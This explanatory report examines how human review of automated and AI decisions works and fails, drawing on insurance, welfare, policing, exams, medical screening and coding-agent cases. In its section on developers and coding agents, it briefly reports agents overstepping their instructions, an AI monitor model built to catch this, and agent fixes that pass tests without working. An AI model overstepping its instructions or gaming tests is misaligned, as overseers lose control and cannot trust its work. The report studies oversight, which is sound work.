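UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. After a hospital stay, some patients need weeks of daily nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility, and the plan pays only while that care is medically necessary. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, makes many of the decisions about whether it still is. Its program, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients and forecasts how long the patient will need to stay.

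Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, as the insurance critic Potter recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026). Lokken's estate and other patients sued. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that a program that forecast the length of stays in effect made the decisions. It also alleges that the company told staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from it. The claim about the 1% target rests on internal documents that the news outlet STAT described, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If it is true, staff had the authority to depart from the forecast but a strong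 reason not to.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes any decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two kinds of reviewer. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, deal with patients and facilities. They can approve care, but if they can't establish that it is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who alone can deny coverage. According to the company, these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, which only helps staff and families plan for the patient's discharge.

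Even on this account, the program could affect who loses coverage. Coordinators use it to help schedule checks on whether a patient still qualifies, though the company adds that they rely on their own clinical judgement for the final schedule. A patient with a short forecast may therefore be checked sooner, and a physician who never sees the forecast could decide her case earlier because of it.

The patients put the program's error rate at 90%, which is their estimate of the share of denials reversed on appeal, but patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The patients also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but they took this figure from a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

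Better figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on whether to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all denials. They might have reversed many more if the other 82% had been appealed.

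naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of its denials. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, reversed 99.7% of the denials that its own members appealed, according to a letter that two senators on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) sent to the company in July. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because an appeal can bring new medical records. But a rate this high is hard to explain by paperwork alone.

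These figures don't test nH Predict, because they concern requests for admission, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for those in May 2023, a year before the data begin. If that is right, physicians refused these patients on their own judgement, and the insurers then abandoned nearly every contested refusal. That would still weaken the company's defence, which offers the physicians' involvement as the safeguard.

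Senators had already looked into the influence of automation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'* reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in its 2024 report that a company committee had approved an automated authorisation model after learning that it made reviews faster and increased denials. The insurers insisted that humans made every final denial, but according to the senators' letter, the subcommittee documented ways employees may have been pressured to follow the machine's recommendations. naviHealth was taking over more of the work in the same years, so the rise in denials can't be attributed to any one program.

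The lawsuit may show how much the physicians relied on nH Predict. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case is now about whether the company delivered the human oversight it had promised its customers.

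In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017 (*Order*, 2026). They include records of why naviHealth built the nH Predict program, whether it intended the program to replace physicians' judgement, how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board assessed it, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and physicians. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The court did not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

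The patients want compensation for, among other things, the extra premium they say they paid for a review they didn't get, as they explain in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a late defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", under which courts generally won't second-guess a price that a regulator has approved. The judge also moved one deadline and asked both sides to propose others. In May, Elkins had given the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and had set December 2027 as the date the case would be ready for trial, in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), but both dates may slip.

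Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Potter also describes a third case, in which patients allege that physicians at the insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, a physician formally decided each claim without time to open the file.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud. Officials examined the riskiest ones by hand and had the authority to clear them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model used applicants' nationality as an indicator, and ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that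 the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

If a family couldn't document a small part of its own contribution to the childcare costs, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

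The official inquiries put much of the blame for the scandal on people, though it is often retold as a story about a racist algorithm. Some families came under suspicion without a risk score. When an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency, it could stop payments to all the parents who used it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated one such case, which involved 232 families. An advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner later called the treatment of these parents "institutional bias". The harsh repayment rule came from the officials' strict reading of the law.

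Parents could also object to a decision and go to court, a protection that many laws on automated decisions rely on. This didn't help most of them, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until 2019. The parliamentary committee criticised the judges, the ministers and parliament itself. People had reviewed these cases at several levels, but at each level they had applied the same rule.

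### Durham's arrests and England's exam grades

Police in Durham, in north-east England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) around 2016. It forecast, mainly from criminal history, whether an arrested person had a high, moderate or low risk of reoffending within two years. People at moderate risk could avoid prosecution by completing a rehabilitation programme. The custody officer saw the forecast and made the decision.

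Marion Oswald and colleagues, who included one of the tool's developers and a senior member of the Durham force, described HART in a 2018 article. In a test on arrests from 2013, its forecasts were right about 63% of the time. Its developers deliberately designed it to overestimate a person's risk more often than underestimate it. Officers' own forecasts matched HART's in only a little over half of cases, so officers don't seem to have simply copied them. But the comparison didn't establish who was right when the forecasts differed, so it can't show whether officers' judgement improved the decisions. Durham has since stopped using the tool.

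In England's 2020 exam grading, people were involved before and after the algorithm ran, but nobody checked whether the grade it gave each pupil was right for that pupil. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so teachers estimated a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a model that gave each school roughly the spread of grades it had achieved in earlier years, adjusted for its current pupils' past results. Pupils received those grades in order of rank, except in very small classes, where the teachers' estimates counted.

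The model lowered 39% of teachers' estimates for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. A brilliant pupil at a school with a weak record could lose her place without anyone looking at her work. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, Ofqual argued that this wasn't automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff were involved. This is the kind of argument that worried Green about laws restricting only "solely" automated decisions.

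After four days of protest, the government let pupils keep their teacher's estimate if it was higher than the algorithm's grade. This removed the algorithm's injustices but didn't make the grades accurate. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish breast screening programme had strong human review before it had AI, since two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which images needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening supported by an AI program called Transpara. The program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also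 marked suspicious areas on high-risk images. The radiologists could see the score, and they decided which women to call back for further tests.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They had followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some are new and fast-growing, but others are tumours that the radiologists missed.

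| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no meaningful increase in false alarms. The effect on interval cancers is less certain. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have harmed the woman.

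The design probably explains much of the success. The program directed the radiologists' attention but left the decision to them, and a radiologist still looked at every image. They could check the program against the image and had years of practice reading such images. A Dutch official with an unexplained risk score had nothing comparable. A suspicious reading led to more tests rather than directly to treatment, so acting on a doubt carried fairly little risk. The hospitals also learned which readings had been wrong, from biopsies within weeks and from interval cancers within two years. But the trial compared two whole systems, so it can't show which of these features mattered most. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show that the radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes. It took place in one country with one AI product.

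A larger study from Germany provides rare data on how often reviewers reject an AI's warnings in routine work. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 on about 460,000 women in the national breast screening programme, whose radiologists could choose whether to use AI. When a radiologist using the AI judged an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted a second look. This happened in 3,959 examinations. The radiologists accepted the warning in 1,077 of them (27%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The count doesn't show how many cancers were among the 2,882 examinations where they dismissed it.

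### Do reviewers lose their skill?

The radiologists in Sweden kept practising because they still had to read the images. If AI does most of the routine work, reviewers might gradually lose the skill they need to notice its errors.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting these growths at the end of 2021. After that, doctors had AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

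Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, the most important type of growth, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they had started using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients such as age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive without them.

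There are good reasons to doubt that skill loss explains the whole drop. The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the results. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the centres performed 795 colonoscopies before the change and 1,382 after it, including those with AI. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

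In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also less than the 28.4% found before they had any AI. The program should have made up for at least some lost attention, and other trials have usually found that such programs increase detection. So a change in patients or workload probably contributed to the drop. Comparing results with and without AI within the second period doesn't show whether the doctors had become worse, because it measures only how much the AI helped at the time.

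Evidence from other fields suggests that people lose some skills faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with less automation than they were used to. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position. Those mental skills matter more for a person reviewing AI decisions.

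Some reviewers may never acquire the skill to check an AI's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, while those who didn't scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. But the study covered a single short session, and some participants who asked the AI for explanations learned well.

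### Developers who supervise software agents

Software developers now oversee AI as part of their daily work. An AI agent can plan a change to a program, edit the files and run commands, and it may ask the developer's permission as it works. This is a favourable setting for human oversight because the developer is usually an expert, chose to use the agent and has to deal with the consequences.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used AI agents several times a week. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Laws on human oversight mostly concern watching and reviewing, but a developer who denies an agent access to a database beforehand doesn't have to notice in time that it is about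 to delete the data.

The developers found it hard to review large amounts of code that they hadn't written, so they took shortcuts. Some treated the code as correct if it passed its tests. That is quick, but Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other research that found agent-written fixes that pass the tests and still don't work. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The developers were describing their own habits, so the study can't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers chose heavy users on purpose, and expect less experienced people to struggle more.

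Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of its coding agent's requests for permission. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to intervening when something looked wrong.

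A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. The rate doesn't show the more important fact of whether the 7% that users refused included the dangerous requests. Anthropic worried that people stop paying attention after many requests, and introduced a second AI model that can review actions in the user's place. In Anthropic's tests, this model caught 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. By the formula for human review, a reviewer with those rates reduces errors if more than about one action in 200 is harmful. Comparing people with this model would require the same two rates for them.

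### What the cases share, and the cases nobody hears about

Reviewers failed in different ways. Durham's officers often disagreed with their tool, Dutch officials applied a cruel rule that no algorithm had written, and no one compared England's exam grades with the pupils' work. But the American insurers, the Dutch tax administration and Ofqual all relied on the people they had harmed to expose their mistakes. Patients had to appeal, parents had to go to court and pupils had to protest. Many such people are ill, poor or unaware that anything went wrong, and the organisation saves money or trouble if they stay silent. In breast screening, by contrast, doctors usually learn of a missed cancer whether or not the woman complains.

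This comparison rests on a handful of cases, which are not a fair sample. Journalists, lawyers and parliaments investigate disasters, but they have no reason to investigate when a bank employee notices that a debt was paid off and approves the loan. The reported successes are also unrepresentative, because a hospital that joins a randomised trial is probably better organised than most, and companies are more likely to publish figures that reflect well on them. We can therefore learn from these cases how human oversight breaks down, but not how often it does.

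The American insurers show how much this selection can matter. In June 2024 they reversed 95% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. For a study published in 2022, the same inspector general had experts re-examine a random sample of 250 denials from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not anyone had appealed. The experts found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The two studies cover different years and different kinds of care, but much of the gap probably comes from who appeals.

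## What makes human review more likely to work?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four conditions a reviewer must meet to prevent harm reliably: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions help distinguish problems that need different kinds of help, such as a physician having a minute for each insurance claim and a tax official seeing a risk score without reasons.

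### The four conditions

Reviewers need more than formal authority to be able to change an outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the right to change a person's category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An adviser in such an office could see that the program had misjudged someone and still be unable to correct it.

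Reviewers need information about the system as well as the case. If they don't know what a score measures, they have little basis for deciding when to disregard it. Courts in the Basque Country, for example, use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores and didn't know how to use them in their decisions.

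Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had the means to stop the car but was distracted by her phone. But some monitoring jobs are so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander, and US accident investigators also faulted Uber for not doing enough to ensure that its drivers paid attention.

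Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how human review can fail when reviewers' intentions don't fit their role. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and often sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their managers set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. Wanting to meet the targets was enough to undermine the checks, even if no employee wished anyone harm.

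Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. If so, it is unfair to blame a reviewer who lacked one of them. Reviewers seem to see it similarly. In a drone oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than people who had one.

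The conditions are useful for working out why a review failed, but they are little help in making one succeed. Sterz and colleagues define access to information to include knowing that a risk exists and which action would prevent it. A reviewer who knows that, can act on it and wants to will nearly always succeed, so the hard part is getting her that knowledge. Sterz and colleagues also don't specify how much of each condition is enough, arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions program need different kinds of oversight.

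### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS builds on these conditions and lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of reviewers. Two assumptions about the technology are that a system will face only the situations its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a person when an unusual one arises. Welfare software that receives conflicting income records may decide the case itself unless someone has designed it to stop and refer the case to a person.

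Seven of the assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, and that people and machines together do better than either alone. They assume that reviewers have real authority to disagree and an interface that lets them do so in time. They also expect explanations to improve oversight, and reviewers to make up for a poor system. The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are in a fit state to do it, and have the right intentions.

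The experiments already described support much of this list, especially the doubts about combining people and machines. Some of the EDPS's examples are weaker. It presents Durham's risk tool as a classic case of automation bias, although officers there often disagreed with the tool. It also lists faith in explanations as a mistake, then recommends that systems explain their decisions. Both can be right, because an explanation can be necessary without being sufficient, but an organisation that followed only the recommendation could easily make the mistake.

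The EDPS also recommends that organisations give reviewers stable employment, enough time, and training that includes examples of the system failing. It says organisations should support reviewers who override the system and, when something goes wrong, investigate the whole process without making the reviewer a scapegoat. For critical decisions, it suggests a second reviewer, who may work without knowing what the first one decided. It also wants outside auditors to check how much reviewers depend on the system, and organisations to collect feedback from the people affected.

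### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making reviewers more sceptical of AI advice is easier than making them better at telling when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, including written explanations. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Their overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. Random overrides would have introduced three errors for every one they fixed, so people probably did only somewhat better than chance.

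Reviewers are more likely to think for themselves if they judge the case before they see the AI's answer. Otherwise the answer can anchor them, so that they notice mainly the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly countered this effect, although participants found the system less acceptable.

But people who answer before seeing an AI's advice may also defend their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI. They adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident. Sticking with a confident answer helps only to the extent that confident people are right more often. The physicians who consulted the dermatology assistant CORA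 also answered first, and they often did not take its correct advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining independent human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice, and reports that this improves accuracy. Either approach requires the reviewer to work through the whole case, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Explanations have had mixed results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with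 guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions about diabetes. The reflection may have helped by getting people to think about the explanation instead of just accepting it.

*First Impressions* also cites evidence that showing people a model's confidence can bring their trust closer to the model's reliability. This depends on the confidence being informative, and language models' stated confidence is frequently inaccurate, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), guidance written for the Australian government.

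Training seems to work better when it includes the system's actual mistakes. The EDPS cites research on industrial process control in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. General instruction may not be enough, since planted errors misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. Sterz and colleagues note that studies have found inconsistent benefits from training.

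An experiment with programmers suggests that feedback on reviewers' own misses can help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors before this feedback and 51% after. The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

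Participants' vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one training session before starting the job won't do much for a reviewer who then sees only correct outputs for a month.

### Remedies that rest mainly on recommendation

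Planted errors are meant to solve this problem. Airport security systems insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately show the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends adapting this method to the oversight of automated decisions. A bank could add invented applications with known mistakes to an employee's queue, provided it removed them before they affected anyone. Airport screening is a promising model, but a loan file takes longer to read than an X-ray image, and employees might learn to recognise the invented applications.

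The case for protecting staff who override AI decisions rests largely on what happens without protection, as in the Polish job centres. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where an employer measures how many cases staff complete. This would restore reviewers' power to change outcomes, but it wouldn't make them better at choosing which ones to change. The European hiring professionals who felt free to ignore their program gained nothing from that freedom.

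Logs of overrides can help an organisation find recurring mistakes in its system, but they may also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who must file a report whenever she disagrees with the system may let a doubtful output pass because she can't fully explain her doubt. Agreeing takes only one click. An organisation could even out the burden by also asking reviewers to explain a random selection of their agreements. It is still a hypothesis that reporting requirements discourage overrides, as is the idea that having to justify their decisions makes reviewers more careful.

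### Sixty-three seconds per case

None of these remedies helps much if the reviewer has no time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewing time available. Suppose a bank employee has 400 loan decisions to review in a seven-hour day. That leaves 63 seconds for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the bank needs about 67 hours of reviewing a day, or nearly ten employees.

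*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners review applications less thoroughly when they have less time. After promotions that cut the hours they were allotted for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

The bank could instead send the employee only the 40 decisions with the program's lowest confidence scores. She would then have ten and a half minutes for each, but nobody would look at the other 360. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the errors are among those 40.

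Suppose 20 of the 400 decisions are wrong. The employee catches a quarter of the errors she sees if she spends 63 seconds on each decision, and 70% if she spends ten minutes. At either speed, she wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions she reviews. If she reviews all 400, she corrects five errors but adds about eight, which leaves the bank with about 23. If she reviews only the 40 doubtful cases and they contain half of the errors, she corrects seven and adds perhaps one, which leaves about 14. By the earlier formula, reviewing everything reduces errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. In the doubtful group, where a quarter of the decisions are wrong, the threshold is three times.

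If the program's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only two of the 20 will be among the 40 cases, and the total will hardly change. The case of the woman with the paid-off debt shows how this can happen. The program's information was out of date, but nothing in it indicated that her score might be wrong.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful version of selective referral. The program produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains a single answer, the program decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from such a set. The chosen probability is an average across cases, so some decisions that no person sees will be wrong.

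To learn about those, the bank has to check some of the 360 at random. If the employee checked four of them each day in place of four of her 40 doubtful cases, she would have checked 200 after ten weeks. With ten errors a day among the 360, her sample would contain five or six. That would show the bank that errors are getting through, but most of the affected applicants would not have their errors corrected. The EDPS objects to relying on samples for this reason, and because a sample can miss errors that mainly affect a small group. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure.

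Auditing more automated decisions can reduce the total number of cases that people review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a fraud team that could automate a type of decision only after audits had shown it to be safe enough. In one set of transactions, people reviewed 27% of all cases when the team audited 5% of the automated ones, 23% when it audited 10%, and 38% when it audited 30%. The 5% rate led to more review than the 10% rate because it gave the team too little evidence to automate as much. The best rate differed between datasets, so an organisation would have to find its own.

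### How an organisation can test its own review

An auditor could check whether the bank has trained its reviewers, warned them about automation bias and given them a way to stop the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a company can pass such a checklist without its reviewers catching any errors. The auditor could instead test whether reviewers detect errors, but this costs more and requires people who know how to run such studies. The results may also not apply to another workplace or a new version of the system.

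Reid and colleagues, who write about organisations that run teams of AI agents, describe two ways to do such a test. An organisation can insert outputs it knows are wrong into the normal queue and count how many its reviewers catch. It can also have people re-examine past cases with plenty of time, then compare their findings with what reviewers catch under an ordinary workload. If the gap is large, the reviewers can probably do the job but don't have the time. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting each reviewer's workload, and slowing the system down or adding staff when the limit is exceeded.

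The bank also needs to include correct decisions in the test. Suppose it mixes 20 wrong decisions and 80 correct ones into a month's work, and the employee overrides eight of the wrong ones and four of the correct ones. She is eight times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. If the program is wrong 10% of the time, she would have to be more than nine times as likely for her review to remove more errors than it adds, so it probably adds slightly more. But with only 20 wrong decisions in the test, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%, so the bank should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about her.

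Errors planted to test reviewers may be easier to spot than real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a check for software that would also work here. It divides the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. If she misses 60% of the system's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is two, and a test using only planted errors would overstate how well she catches real ones. Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers override a system with how often it is wrong.

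An override rate is hard to interpret without that comparison, as was the approval rate for Anthropic's coding agent. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could reflect either good judgement or automation bias.

Reviewers' own ratings of how well they did are not a reliable measure of their performance. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they had missed the hidden error. Time was a better indicator. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. But if a bank rewarded reviewers for taking longer, they would probably just slow down without catching more errors.

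Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, recommend comparing the system's performance with and without oversight, and measuring reviewers' mental load and how long they take to resolve a problem. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for writing down who monitors what and who may intervene. When they tried it on a hiring process, they noticed that two people shared the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other. An organisation can find such a flaw this way before it starts reviewing cases.

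### When the reviewer cannot tell right from wrong

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, in which a company installs a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The EDPS quotes her conclusion that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

Human review sometimes works better when the reviewer is more skilled. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%. But skill doesn't let a loan officer verify a forecast that an applicant will default. If all the figures in her file are right, he can only compare the program's forecast with his own. The bank can't test him with planted errors either, because nobody knows which forecasts are wrong. It can later compare thousands of forecasts with what borrowers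 did, at least for the loans it granted, but that tests the program, and the officer can't do it while reviewing a file.

Langer, Lazar and Baum note that fairness has several definitions and that a system can't satisfy them all at once. A reviewer told to correct unfair outputs can't do so consistently until someone has decided which definition applies.

The EDPS thinks some systems should not be used. One of its examples is software that claims to recognise job applicants' emotions. If such a program reports that a candidate lacked enthusiasm, a recruiter can rewatch the interview but has no reliable way to find out what she felt.

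## How strongly does the public support human oversight, and whom does it hold responsible?

Large majorities want a person involved when AI helps to decide something about them, but polls often combine several different preferences. A woman applying for a loan might want a bank employee to decide without any AI. She might accept a score as long as the employee makes the decision, or accept the program's decision as long as somebody checks it. Or she might care more about whether the government has tested the program than about the employee's role. A bank that satisfies one of these preferences could still disappoint people who hold the others.

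Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 US adults in 2026 about a legal right to interact with a real person. According to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?*, 79% wanted that right in medical and mental health care, 76% in legal proceedings, 74% in education and essential services, and about 73% in government. People across political parties supported the right, as did people who use AI every day.

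A benefits office could honour such a right by providing a clerk who explains the computer's decision but can't change it. Its officials could also use AI where claimants don't see it. The 79% therefore shows that people want to be able to reach someone, but not whether they want that person to decide or how many of them would object to the AI.

### A person instead of AI, or a person who checks it?

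Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, a survey led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 US adults more directly who should decide on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that, for each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all. Smaller groups would let AI assist without making the final decision, with 34% supporting this for hiring and 26% for parole.

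So about half of Americans want AI kept out of decisions like these, an option that laws on human oversight don't offer. The exact percentages are uncertain because the participants came from online panels that people choose to join. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, region and other traits, but people who sign up for surveys may still think differently about technology.

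The survey let people choose between AI alone, AI as an assistant and no AI, but it didn't ask about a decision that AI makes and a person then checks. Kirchberger (2026) included that option in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, which asked 524 US adults in November 2025 which of several arrangements they would "trust the most" if they needed a complex diagnosis. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, and 26.7% chose a doctor who makes the diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it. Only 7.8% chose an AI that makes the diagnosis first and a doctor who then "reviews and confirms it".

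The question makes human review look less popular than it is, because people could pick only one arrangement. Somebody who trusts a doctor alone the most may still find a reviewed AI diagnosis acceptable. The wording also describes a doctor who confirms the AI's diagnosis and doesn't mention overruling it, so people could reasonably have assumed that the doctor would approve whatever the AI said. Respondents were worried about this, with 81% very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI without questioning it.

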